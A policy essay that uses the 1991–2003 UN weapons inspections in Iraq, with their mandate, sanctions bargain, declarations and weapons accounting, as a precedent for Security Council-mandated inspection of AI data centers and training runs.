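# The UN weapons inspections in Iraq as a precedent for Council-mandated inspection of AI facilities

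## The inspections in Iraq and the question they raise for AI

Between 1991 and 2003, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for long-range missiles. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security, ordered it to let them in. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear sites around the world, handled the nuclear programme. In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

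Governments and UN officials now talk about international oversight of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. If the Council decided to force inspectors on a state building such systems, Iraq would be its fullest precedent. It is unclear how much of that experience would apply to data centers, and the answer probably differs from one part of the inspection system to the next.

### From the ceasefire to the invasion

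Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Council responded with a trade embargo, and early in 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out. In April the Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687. According to the Arms Control Association's *Relevant UN Security Council Resolutions*, the resolution kept the embargo in force until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

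According to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April 1991 and submitted its first declaration twelve days later. It admitted to having some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, but denied having a biological weapons programme. This denial was false, and Iraq maintained versions of it for four years. The first chemical inspection began on 9 June. Later that month, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots into the air to keep inspectors away from a convoy carrying calutrons, large machines for enriching uranium. In September, another team found many documents on Iraq's efforts to get a nuclear weapon. Iraq would not let the team leave with them, and the inspectors spent four days in the parking lot until the Council's president threatened enforcement.

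In March 1992 Iraq disclosed another 89 missiles and more chemical weapons, and said it had destroyed most of these undeclared items on its own the previous summer. Doing so without inspectors present violated resolution 687. It also meant the inspectors could not count the destroyed missiles themselves, a problem they never fully solved.

Much of the work did go forward. In November 1993 Iraq accepted the Council's plans for ongoing monitoring, which it had called unlawful in 1991. The plans relied on open-ended visits, cameras, tags and declarations to show that Iraq was not rebuilding its weapons programmes. In June 1994 UNSCOM finished destroying large quantities of chemical agents and production equipment. On 1 July 1995 Iraq conceded that it had run an offensive biological programme, but denied having put any agent into weapons. In August General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge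 of all the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons and withdrew its latest "full, final and complete disclosure", the comprehensive account that the Council demanded of each programme. By the United Nations' count, this was the third disclosure on biology that Iraq had submitted. Iraq submitted two more, and in September 1997 an international panel of experts unanimously found the fifth incomplete and technically flawed.

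UNSCOM spent its last phase largely on disputes over access and over who the inspectors were. Iraq expelled the commission's American staff in November 1997 and took them back a week later after Russian mediation. It also declared eight "presidential sites" closed to inspectors. Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and negotiated special rules for entering them, and by early April inspectors had visited all eight on mission 243. Iraq stopped cooperating again that autumn. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December 1998, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing the same night.

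For almost four years after that, no UNSCOM or UNMOVIC inspector worked in Iraq. The Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, but Iraq kept it out until the United States was openly preparing for war. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. Kelley (2023), who took part in the IAEA's work, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Iraq had "completely reversed course" and cooperated extensively with the agency in the hope of putting off an invasion. By his account, the IAEA thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme of any kind remained. The invasion still began on 20 March 2003, and the American-led search that followed found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons either.

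Iraq is hard to cite as either a success or a failure. It gave up or destroyed its weapons under inspection and sanctions, as intended, but the inspectors could not convince the governments whose belief mattered most that it had done so. A similar body for AI would have to secure compliance and also convince governments of it, and doing the first well does not guarantee the second.

### Chapter VII and the veto

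The Council's power to do all this came from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The UN ordinarily may not intervene in a state's domestic jurisdiction, which would normally include its laboratories and factories, but Chapter VII is the exception. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as sanctions, under Article 41, and military action under Article 42. Every UN member has agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council does not legally need the target's consent.

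Such a decision is hard to pass. It needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, though not by abstaining. In practice, the Council cannot use Chapter VII against a permanent member, and will rarely use it against a state that a permanent member wants to protect. Once an open-ended measure is in force, lifting it takes a new resolution, which a single permanent member can also veto.

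In 1991 the Council didn't need a subtle theory of what counts as a threat to the peace, because Iraq had annexed a neighbour, had no veto and had just lost a war to a coalition acting with the Council's authority. It would need one for AI, because it would have to determine under Article 39 that a data center, or the computation inside it, threatened international peace, possibly before anyone had been harmed. *Aware but Unwired*, a study that New York University's Center on International Cooperation published in September 2026, lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among the things the Council has left undeveloped.

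### What there would be to inspect

Producing a modern AI model takes a great deal of calculation, usually called compute. Specialised chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), do this work by performing huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of these chips in racks, with fast connections between them and the cooling and power they need. A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds the system text, images or practice tasks, and a program adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the system performs well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

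The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish a run of 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 7 megawatts, roughly the consumption of several thousand homes. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive sold in ordinary shops.

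So there is something large for an inspector to find, at least while the run lasts. A nerve-agent shell is illegal whenever an inspector finds it, whatever its owner planned to do with it. But the chips used for a forbidden training run might forecast the weather or serve a chatbot the week before and the week after, so finding them would not by itself prove a violation. Once the run ends, the hardware looks as it did at the start. The remaining evidence is in logs, power and purchasing records, the memory of the staff and the weights themselves.

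This makes chips similar to what UN documents on Iraq called dual-use items, which had permitted uses but could also serve a forbidden one. Iraq's dual-use fermenters and machine tools were far harder for inspectors to deal with than its missiles. Proscribed items, those that resolution 687 banned outright, could be destroyed immediately, but dual-use equipment required continued monitoring.

A second difference is that model weights are easy to copy and move. The calutrons that Iraq tried to drive away in 1991 were so bulky that inspectors could chase the trucks, and the UN later had them destroyed. An inspector who deletes one copy of a model's weights still doesn't know how many others exist, and destroying the chips that trained the model doesn't remove it. The closest equivalent in Iraq was probably a seed culture of bacteria, which is small, easy to hide and able to multiply. Iraq's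 false account held up longest in biology. The AI inspector's task would be harder still, because growing a culture into a weapon takes a plant like Al-Hakam, Iraq's main production site, which UNSCOM had destroyed by mid-1996, whereas running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

Resolution 687 banned missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and a rule for AI could similarly set a limit on the number of computing operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed limit would cover fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. A rule about what a model can do would stay useful for longer but would be much harder to check from outside the facility. Inspectors in Iraq also dealt with one government that was responsible for nearly everything, whereas an AI facility usually belongs to a company, which may be training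 its own model or renting the chips to a customer in another country.

### The UN and AI in late 2026

No Council resolution gives anyone the power to inspect an AI facility. The Council does discuss AI, most recently on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. António Guterres, now in his last weeks as Secretary-General, asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Verifying risks in this sense means testing models, which is quite different from verifying that a state has obeyed a prohibition. The rest of his speech dealt largely with AI on the battlefield and with disinformation. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which carries the UN's coverage of the meeting,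 also mentions an informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security that first met on 18 November.

The day before the debate, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports much the same. The UN News text in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes a softer request, that states "begin discussions". It says the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and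 help for countries that lack the means, but it does not list compulsory entry to premises.

Still, there is demand for measures that can be verified. In September, as leading developers were talking about a slowdown, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The UN has also been building forums outside the Council. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July. On the opening day, the UN's independent scientific panel on AI presented a preliminary report that found safeguards were falling behind the technology (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Such forums can spread knowledge and perhaps build agreement, but they cannot order a state to admit inspectors.

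Only the Council can do that, and the Center on International Cooperation doubts that it will soon create even a dedicated body or a new agenda item on AI. Either would need a consensus among the permanent members that the centre says does not exist, so it considers adapting existing tools the realistic course. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold a veto. The US government so far seems to prefer lighter oversight. The Brussels Times notes that President Trump gathered AI executives in September to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

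### Why study an inspection that nobody agreed to

Writers on how to verify an AI agreement have mostly looked elsewhere for models. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements, none of them in Iraq: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the organisation that polices the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Leaving Iraq out is sensible if the aim is an agreement between the leading AI powers, since the Council could not force inspection on either of them. The paper also gives good evidence for including inspection in any such agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees for years after joining it.

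These regimes all rest on consent. States joined them, helped to write the rules and could leave. Russia halted START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty the following February. On paper, some of the treaties allow inspections over a government's objections. A member of the chemical convention can demand a challenge inspection of another at twelve hours' notice, and the other may not refuse, but no state asked for one in the convention's first quarter-century. The IAEA has a comparable right to call a "special inspection" under its ordinary agreements. Kelley considers that right forfeited through some fifty years of disuse, with minor exceptions in Romania and North Korea in the early 1990s, and attributes the disuse to the agency's fear of the crisis that a demand might set off. The treaties offer very little evidence of what happens when inspectors keep insisting,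 year after year, against a government that wants them gone.

Inspections that states agree to by treaty also depend on the Council for enforcement. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation can report a violation to the Council but cannot enforce anything themselves, and Russian vetoes helped to leave Syria's use of chemical weapons largely unresolved. An AI treaty built on the same pattern would have the same last resort, so Iraq matters even to someone who thinks AI facilities will only ever be inspected by agreement.

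Kelley, who took part in the South African, Libyan and Iraqi cases, warns against treating any one case as a template. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret and then invited the IAEA to confirm it. A handful of people resolved the weapons questions through cooperative visits. Libya voluntarily gave up a failing programme after watching the invasion of Iraq. Of the three, only Iraq was inspected under a Council mandate, and that took a large, quasi-military operation.

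The contrast between imposed and agreed inspection needs qualifying, because Iraq also gave its formal agreement several times, though each time under pressure. It accepted resolution 687 in 1991 and the monitoring plans in 1993, and it signed the memorandum on the presidential sites in 1998. In the summer of 1993, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM put cameras on two missile test stands, then agreed after the Council warned of serious consequences. By contrast, American and Soviet negotiators had written round-the-clock monitoring of certain sites into the first START treaty because each side wanted to monitor the other.

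## The Council's mandate and the promise to lift sanctions

Iraq had little choice about accepting the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991). Paragraph 33 made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq's official notice that it accepted the terms, and coalition troops were still in the country. The Council adopted the resolution on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba voting against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining.

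Charles Duelfer, who became UNSCOM's deputy chairman in 1993, argues that the inspections in Iraq were "coercive disarmament" rather than arms control. In *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* (2026), an essay on how the war with Iran might end, he points out that Iraq did not volunteer for inspection, and that the inspectors could in principle go anywhere and do anything to account for its weapons. Because the resolution was a ceasefire and not a peace treaty, military action could resume if Iraq broke the terms.

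### What Iraq had to give up

The disarmament terms are in section C of the resolution. Under paragraph 8, Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of all its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The paragraph also covered stocks of agents, components, plants for making or repairing the missiles, and every facility for researching, developing or producing the chemical and biological weapons. Under paragraph 12, Iraq had to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, and to hand over any material usable in them to the IAEA for removal.

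An AI version of paragraph 8 would be hard to write. If the Council banned models above some level of ability, the "related" facilities might include almost any large data center. Of the three remedies, rendering a facility harmless is probably the most useful for AI, since a data center could keep doing permitted work under supervision.

Paragraph 9 provided for UNSCOM, and paragraph 13 gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. Both bodies would inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM designated. UNSCOM therefore held the power to designate undeclared sites, even for the IAEA's nuclear inspections.

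The timetable was very short. Iraq had 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything it had to give up, and it used all 15. The Secretary-General had 45 days to propose a plan for UNSCOM's work, and Iraq then had to hand over or destroy its weapons within 45 days of the Council's approval. The IAEA's nuclear work had the same two deadlines. Plans for ongoing monitoring were due after 120 days, on 1 August 1991. If the Council had approved the disarmament plans on the day they were due, the deadline for disarming Iraq would have been 2 July 1991, but UNSCOM was still destroying chemical agents in 1994.

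Even the original timetable would be too slow for AI. A large training run may take only about a month, so a developer could start one on the day of the vote and have the trained weights before the Secretary-General's plan was due. The Council would have to order the developer to stop training immediately and preserve all logs before it had anyone to check compliance.

### What the Council promised in return

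Iraq's economy depended on oil exports, which the 1990 embargo had cut off. Under paragraph 22, the export ban would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed every action in paragraphs 8 to 13.

The terms for goods going into Iraq were different. Paragraph 20 allowed food and, with a committee's approval, other civilian essentials. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the remaining restrictions every sixty days in light of Iraq's policies, including whether it had carried out "all relevant resolutions". These resolutions also covered matters other than weapons, such as missing Kuwaitis and stolen Kuwaiti property. Some members also counted resolution 688, on Iraq's treatment of its own population. So the Council could keep restricting imports for reasons unconnected with weapons,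 but the export ban should have ended with disarmament. In later arguments, people on both sides often spoke of "sanctions" as if the same rule covered imports and exports.

Even the promise to lift the ban on exports depended on "Council agreement". Duelfer writes that the end of the oil embargo was linked to a positive report from the inspectors, but the report could only inform the Council's decision. Any permanent member could block that decision by withholding its agreement, a power MERIP (1995), a publisher of research on the Middle East, called a "reverse veto".

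Paragraph 22 also offered no relief for partial compliance. In a 1999 report to the Council, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003), a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim wrote that the IAEA had completed most of its destruction and removal work by the end of 1992 and had taken the last weapon-usable nuclear material out of Iraq in February 1994. The panel also reported that UNSCOM had destroyed or accounted for 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles. The Council did not ease the export ban in response, although from late 1996 Iraq could sell some oil under UN control to pay for humanitarian goods.

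The panel also noted that both inspection bodies assumed complete verification might be unattainable. If the Council read "all actions" strictly, Iraq might never be able to show that it had qualified for relief. The same wording would work even worse for AI, because no inspector could confirm that a state had deleted every copy of a model's weights. Sanctions that depended on such confirmation would probably never end. It would be better to tie relief to what inspectors can observe, such as the closure of a data center or the transfer of its chips to a monitored site.

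### American policy and Iraq's reply

The United States soon gave Iraq reason to doubt that sanctions would end even if it disarmed completely. On 20 May 1991, before the first chemical inspection, a reporter asked President George H. W. Bush whether they could ever be lifted with Saddam Hussein still in office. *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany* (1991), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, quotes Bush as replying that "at this juncture" he did not want to lift them while Saddam was in power. Moments earlier he had said that the United States would agree to lift them only if Iraq complied with every provision of the UN resolutions. The oil-industry newsletter MEES reported in *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991) that Britain also took the harder line.

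Six years later, in *Policy Speech on Iraq* (Albright, 1997), the new secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said explicitly that the United States disagreed with the nations that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with all the Council's resolutions. She then called the evidence "overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions will never be peaceful", and raised the possibility of a dialogue with whatever government succeeded him.

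In November 1997, after Iraq had expelled UNSCOM's American staff, President Bill Clinton said Iraq had ensured that sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he [Saddam] lasts". This is his best-known remark on the subject, but it is weaker than it sounds, because he said in the same answer that the world could not agree to ease sanctions as long as Iraq was out of compliance (*Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997). Other officials contradicted each other. *Iraq Sanctions*, in which the campaigning group the Institute for Public Accuracy collected officials' statements, includes one by Bill Richardson, the ambassador to the UN, that sanctions might stay on "in perpetuity", and one by Assistant Secretary of State Martin Indyk that the resolutions provided for lifting them after full compliance. It also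 includes Clinton's concession in December 1997 that Saddam probably felt the United States would never vote to lift sanctions whatever he did.

Iraq answered Albright's speech the next day. In the Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), Ambassador Nizar Hamdoon quoted paragraph 22 against her and accused the United States of using Chapter VII to settle accounts. He noted that she had praised the inspectors' progress, and he complained that the sanctions committee had approved only 62 of 359 contracts for food and medicine. Hamdoon was right about the wording of paragraph 22, but Iraq had not met its condition, and that September the international experts again rejected Iraq's account of its biological programme.

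There was a serious case for keeping the sanctions. Albright pointed out that Iraq had blocked inspections and falsified evidence, that the major revelations about its biological weapons had followed a defection, and that Iraq had been caught smuggling missile guidance instruments. Iraq still had more than 7,500 nuclear scientists and technicians, and renewed oil income could have paid for new weapons. Pressure had also worked before. RAND's *Coercing Saddam Hussein* cites Iraq's retreat over long-term monitoring in 1993 and its decision in 1994 to back down from a second invasion of Kuwait.

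American statements cannot explain why Iraq began to cheat, because Iraq submitted its first false declaration a month before Bush's news conference. Duelfer (2010) writes that investigators later learned Saddam's highest priority was to end sanctions while complying as little, and losing as little prestige, as possible. A government with that aim might well have accepted early relief and complied no further.

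Still, the Council could have been strict about the evidence without any member threatening to keep sanctions regardless of it. In both of RAND's examples, Iraq could end the immediate danger by taking one specific step. Albright gave Saddam no such option in her speech, which left him less reason to give up whatever he was still hiding. Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI, for example by saying that a state under inspection must never have advanced models of any kind when the mandate forbids only training runs above a certain size.

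### The dispute over child deaths

Support for the embargo weakened as reports of suffering in Iraq accumulated. Before 1990 the country imported roughly 70 per cent of its food. The bombing in 1991 damaged its water, sewage and electricity systems, and the embargo cut off most of the income it needed for repairs and imports. In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, surveyed 24,000 households in the area under government control. The results implied that young children were dying at more than twice the rate of ten years earlier. Unicef's director said there would have been 500,000 fewer deaths between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) reports that Iraq's UN representative spoke of genocide, while American and British spokespeople blamed Saddam's government.

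The increase was probably far smaller than that. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the Unicef results with three large surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three put the death rate of children under five in the late 1990s at around 40 per thousand births, compared with 131 in the Unicef data. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Iraq's government, which supplied the interviewers, rigged the Unicef survey to get sanctions lifted. The advocacy group GICJ disputes this in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. The later surveys have problems too. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected that mothers were leaving out deaths and had every household interviewed again. But three separate surveys are unlikely to have all missed an increase of that size.

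Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the embargo greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, but they doubt the figure that shaped the argument over sanctions. Iraq's government could shape that figure because it controlled the evidence of the harm sanctions caused. An embargo on AI hardware could raise the same difficulty if a state's hospitals and banks ran on the same data centers as the forbidden work. Outsiders would then need their own way to measure the harm.

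### The 1999 offer of suspension

By December 1999 Iraq had been without UNSCOM for a year, and the Council tried to repair the bargain by offering to suspend sanctions before disarmament was complete. It made the offer in Resolution 1284, which the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* reproduces. Within 60 days of starting work in Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA would each draw up a programme that included the key remaining tasks, and the Council's requirements of Iraq for each task were to be "clearly defined and precise". If Iraq then cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days after both bodies had reported that a reinforced monitoring system was fully running, the Council intended to suspend the ban on exports, and on most civilian imports, for renewable periods of 120 days.

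Iraq could therefore earn a suspension of sanctions by making progress, which had not been possible under paragraph 22. But the Council had only expressed an intention to suspend them. It would need a new decision to start the suspension and another to renew it, and a permanent member could veto either. Ending the suspension would be much easier, because sanctions would return on the fifth working day after the head of UNMOVIC or the IAEA reported that Iraq was not cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise.

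The resolution passed by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) summarises the debate, in which members agreed on little about what they were offering Iraq. China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, asked why Iraq would cooperate if it saw no prospect of relief, and wanted a good report to lead automatically to the suspension of sanctions. Alain Dejammet of France complained that the criteria for suspending and lifting sanctions were open to different interpretations. Peter Burleigh of the United States said that if Iraq met its key obligations, the Council could decide whether to suspend sanctions. Peter van Walsum of the Netherlands said that Resolution 687 had always offered Iraq a way out of sanctions, and that Iraq had given no sign it would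 cooperate for anything less than their unconditional end. Iraq had rejected the text before the vote.

China's proposal would have shifted the decisive veto from some permanent members to others. When sanctions last until the Council votes to end them, any permanent member that wants them to continue can veto their removal. In 1999 those members were the United States and Britain. If sanctions had lapsed after a good report unless the Council voted to keep them, Russia or China could have vetoed the extension. The drafters of an AI mandate will have to choose between the same two rules, and the permanent members will know which of them each rule favours.

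Iraq never got the suspension. The invasion began 113 days after the inspectors returned in 2002. Even if the 120 days of cooperation had started the day they returned, which the resolution did not allow, Iraq would have been a week short.

### Who could be made to accept AI inspections

Duelfer finds it hard to imagine another inspection body that answers to the Council but has such a strong American element. He also doubts that the Council would give the IAEA special coercive powers over Iran, because the agency has to be responsive to many members, some of them with vetoes. Even inspections backed by such powers may not last. Keiger (2006) compares the Iraqi inspections with the Allied inspections of Germany after the First World War and finds that each lasted barely seven years.

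For AI, a more basic obstacle is that the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, both have vetoes. The Council could impose a mandate only on another state, and only if neither power objected. Both might agree if a small, isolated government were training a model that frightened them, but they would be less likely to if the data center belonged to an American company or had been built with Chinese money.

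It is unclear what could replace oil as leverage over such a state. Oil was good leverage because Iraq depended on the income and because tankers and pipelines are easy to watch. Oil was also separate from the weapons, so the Council could have let Iraq sell it again while keeping the arms embargo, which paragraph 24 left in force until the Council made a further decision.

The obvious substitute is a ban on supplying advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, though it would take effect slowly because it would not affect chips already installed. Lifting the ban as a reward would also give the state back the means to do what the Council had forbidden. A better reward might be access to finance and ordinary trade, or staged deliveries of chips to monitored sites. Even then, the Council would lack the threat of renewed war that backed the ceasefire with Iraq, unless its members were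 willing to make such a threat.

The United States and China could also accept a mandate for themselves. This would be arms control in Duelfer's sense, even if the Council adopted it under Chapter VII. A mandate with no end date would have an advantage over a treaty with a withdrawal clause, because each power could veto any attempt to end it. The same reverse veto that kept Iraq under sanctions would hold both powers to their promise, at least in law.

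Enforcement would be harder because either power could veto a penalty against itself. Article 27 of the Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The Council found a way around this for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Foreign Policy (2020) explains that a participant could complain of a breach, and the old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to prevent it. A veto could therefore only help the side that wanted sanctions back. France, Germany and Britain used this "snapback" in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and an AI mandate would be in serious trouble if one of its two main parties did the same. The main leverage would probably be reciprocity, which Iraq could not use against the governments that inspected it. Each power would keep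 to the limits, and keep admitting inspectors, because the other would stop if it did not.

The third possibility is a mandate aimed at a company with data centers in many countries. Council decisions bind states, so the Council would have to order every government to inspect and restrict the company within that government's territory. Resolution 687 contains a model for this. It obliged all states to stop their nationals from supplying Iraq with arms, regardless of existing contracts, and called on them to maintain the national controls needed to do so. The Council could have considerable leverage over a company, which needs chips, electricity, customers and banks. A board of directors may also respond to lost revenue faster than Saddam did, particularly if the terms for getting it back are clear.

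However, the company's home government would have to consent, and for the leading developers that again means the United States or China. Customers who lost the service would suffer some of the harm, much as ordinary Iraqis did. The company could also copy its weights to a country with weaker controls and keep operating there. The Council would need every state with enough chips to apply the terms at the same time, whereas in 1991 a single government could accept them for all of Iraq.

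## Declarations and the accounting of weapons and chips

The United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) describes the Council's system as three inseparable steps: Iraq had to declare its proscribed items, UNSCOM had to verify the declaration, and Iraq then had to give up the items for destruction or removal under international supervision. By 1998 Iraq claimed to have no forbidden weapons left and nothing more of substance to hand over. UNSCOM answered that its mandate did not let it accept "disarmament by declaration alone".

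Gaps in the account therefore counted against Iraq. If a shell was missing, Iraq had to show what had happened to it; UNSCOM did not have to prove that it still existed. Until Iraq did so, UNSCOM would not send the Council the report that could have ended the ban on Iraqi oil. UNSCOM wanted positive evidence that weapons that had once existed were gone, and confirmation that factories able to make new ones were not doing so.

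Putting the burden on Iraq was reasonable because Iraq knew far better than anyone else what it had made. UNSCOM refused to treat its own list of priority questions as complete, because Iraq might then answer only those and keep quiet about anything the inspectors had not heard of. But an honest government with poor records might never finish such an open-ended task.

The Council tried to correct this in Resolution 1284 by requiring precisely defined tasks. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) sorts about 100 open questions into 29 clusters and suggests what Iraq could do to settle each cluster. UNMOVIC believed the Council wanted to protect Iraq from inspectors who kept asking for more evidence. It found that describing a problem was usually much easier than listing every way to solve it.

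An AI inspectorate could probably combine the two approaches. It could tell a state what evidence would close each known gap, and still treat any undeclared data center found later as a violation.

### Iraq's changing account

Iraq's first declaration listed 53 missiles and no biological weapons programme. Less than a month later, on 16 May 1991, Iraq declared more chemical weapons, according to the United Nations chronology. In August it told the first biological inspection team that it had done some research "for defensive military purposes". It made a much larger admission in March 1992, when it disclosed that it had left out 89 missiles, more than the 53 it had declared.

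In resolution 707 of August 1991, the Council demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of each programme. Iraq submitted its first disclosures in May and June 1992 and then kept replacing them. By September 1997 it had submitted three on missiles, three on chemical weapons and five on biological weapons.

Iraq often corrected its account only when it had little choice. The largest revisions followed Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995. In May 1997, Iraq admitted that it had used certain equipment to produce the nerve agent VX, after UNSCOM had shown that its earlier denials were false.

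Each time Iraq corrected its declarations, the inspectors got better information but also learned that the previous "final" account had been wrong. By 1997 they had little reason to believe Iraq even when it was telling the truth. A state that had hidden a training run would also struggle to be believed if it later disclosed it. The Council could give states a short period to correct their first declaration without penalty, though a dishonest state might use that time to hide more.

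### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

Iraqi officials later told UNSCOM that they had kept some weapons for about two months after resolution 687 because they thought Iraq's existence was at risk. They said Hussein Kamel ordered the destruction of filled bombs and warheads, bulk agents, the chemicals for making them, missiles and launchers in early July 1991. UNMOVIC records Iraq's explanation that these items would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", but destroying them in secret complicated and prolonged that process.

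Iraq said it had destroyed about two thirds of its operational missile force in this way, including launchers, warheads and propellants. It also said it had destroyed most of the documents. The inspectors were left with debris and the memories of the people involved. They could dig up engine parts and compare them with the number of missiles Iraq claimed to have destroyed, but they had much more trouble with agents, precursor chemicals and missile fuel. Traces of a nerve agent in a pit may show that Iraq dumped some there, but not whether it dumped one tonne or three.

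UNSCOM also struggled to establish when Iraq had destroyed items. The date mattered because Iraq would have kept an item two years longer than it admitted if, for example, it had destroyed the item in 1993 rather than 1991.

Iraq had a further reason not to provide good evidence about its biological weapons. By its own account, it destroyed the weapons and agents, but it decided to conceal the rest of the programme and converted its main production plant to look civilian. Any record of the destruction would have shown that Iraq had made biological weapons, which it denied until 1995. So even if it did destroy everything in 1991, it could not prove this without giving up that denial. By 1995, it said that the records were gone.

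Twelve years later, Iraq was still looking for a way to prove the quantities. In March 2003 it promised UNMOVIC a proposal for verifying how much VX and anthrax it had destroyed, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and* (2003). In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council that month that inspectors needed credible accounts of the missing items, or the items themselves if they existed. He proposed interviews where authentic documents were unavailable, and Iraq had by then supplied the names of many people who had taken part in the destruction.

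An item could be unaccounted for because Iraq had destroyed it without keeping proof, had never made it and the production figures were wrong, or had hidden it. The search after the invasion found no stockpiles, so most of the missing items had probably been destroyed without proof or never made, but the inspectors had no reliable way to know that at the time.

Destruction without inspectors present would be even more damaging with AI than it was in Iraq, because a deleted model leaves no equivalent of missile fragments for inspectors to examine. A developer who feared punishment could wipe the weights and training logs in an afternoon, and might sincerely consider this compliance. The Council's initial order to preserve logs should therefore also forbid deleting weights or scrapping chips until inspectors can watch.

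### The balance sheet in 1999

UNSCOM tried to turn Iraq's declarations into a material balance for each type of weapon. The calculation is simple:

unaccounted for = (imported + produced) − (used + destroyed + still held)

The hard part is finding a reliable number for each term. Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (1999) shows how much the difficulty varied by type of weapon.

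Imported missiles were the best case for weapons accounting. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819. A foreign seller can say how many missiles were shipped, so inspectors need not rely on the buyer's word for the total. Missiles are also large and leave metal remains.

The panel found much less certainty about the missiles Iraq had built itself. Iraq had not provided the evidence needed to account properly for the main engine components, so UNSCOM compared their estimated weight with that of the ingots and other remnants Iraq presented. The two weights roughly matched, which is useful evidence, but inspectors could not tell from an ingot how many engines had gone into it. Seven home-built missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed were still unaccounted for, as were the propellants. Inspectors had also found no remains of 50 conventional warheads that Iraq listed as destroyed. The "817 of 819"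 figure is therefore accurate for imported missiles but a poor summary of the whole missile programme.

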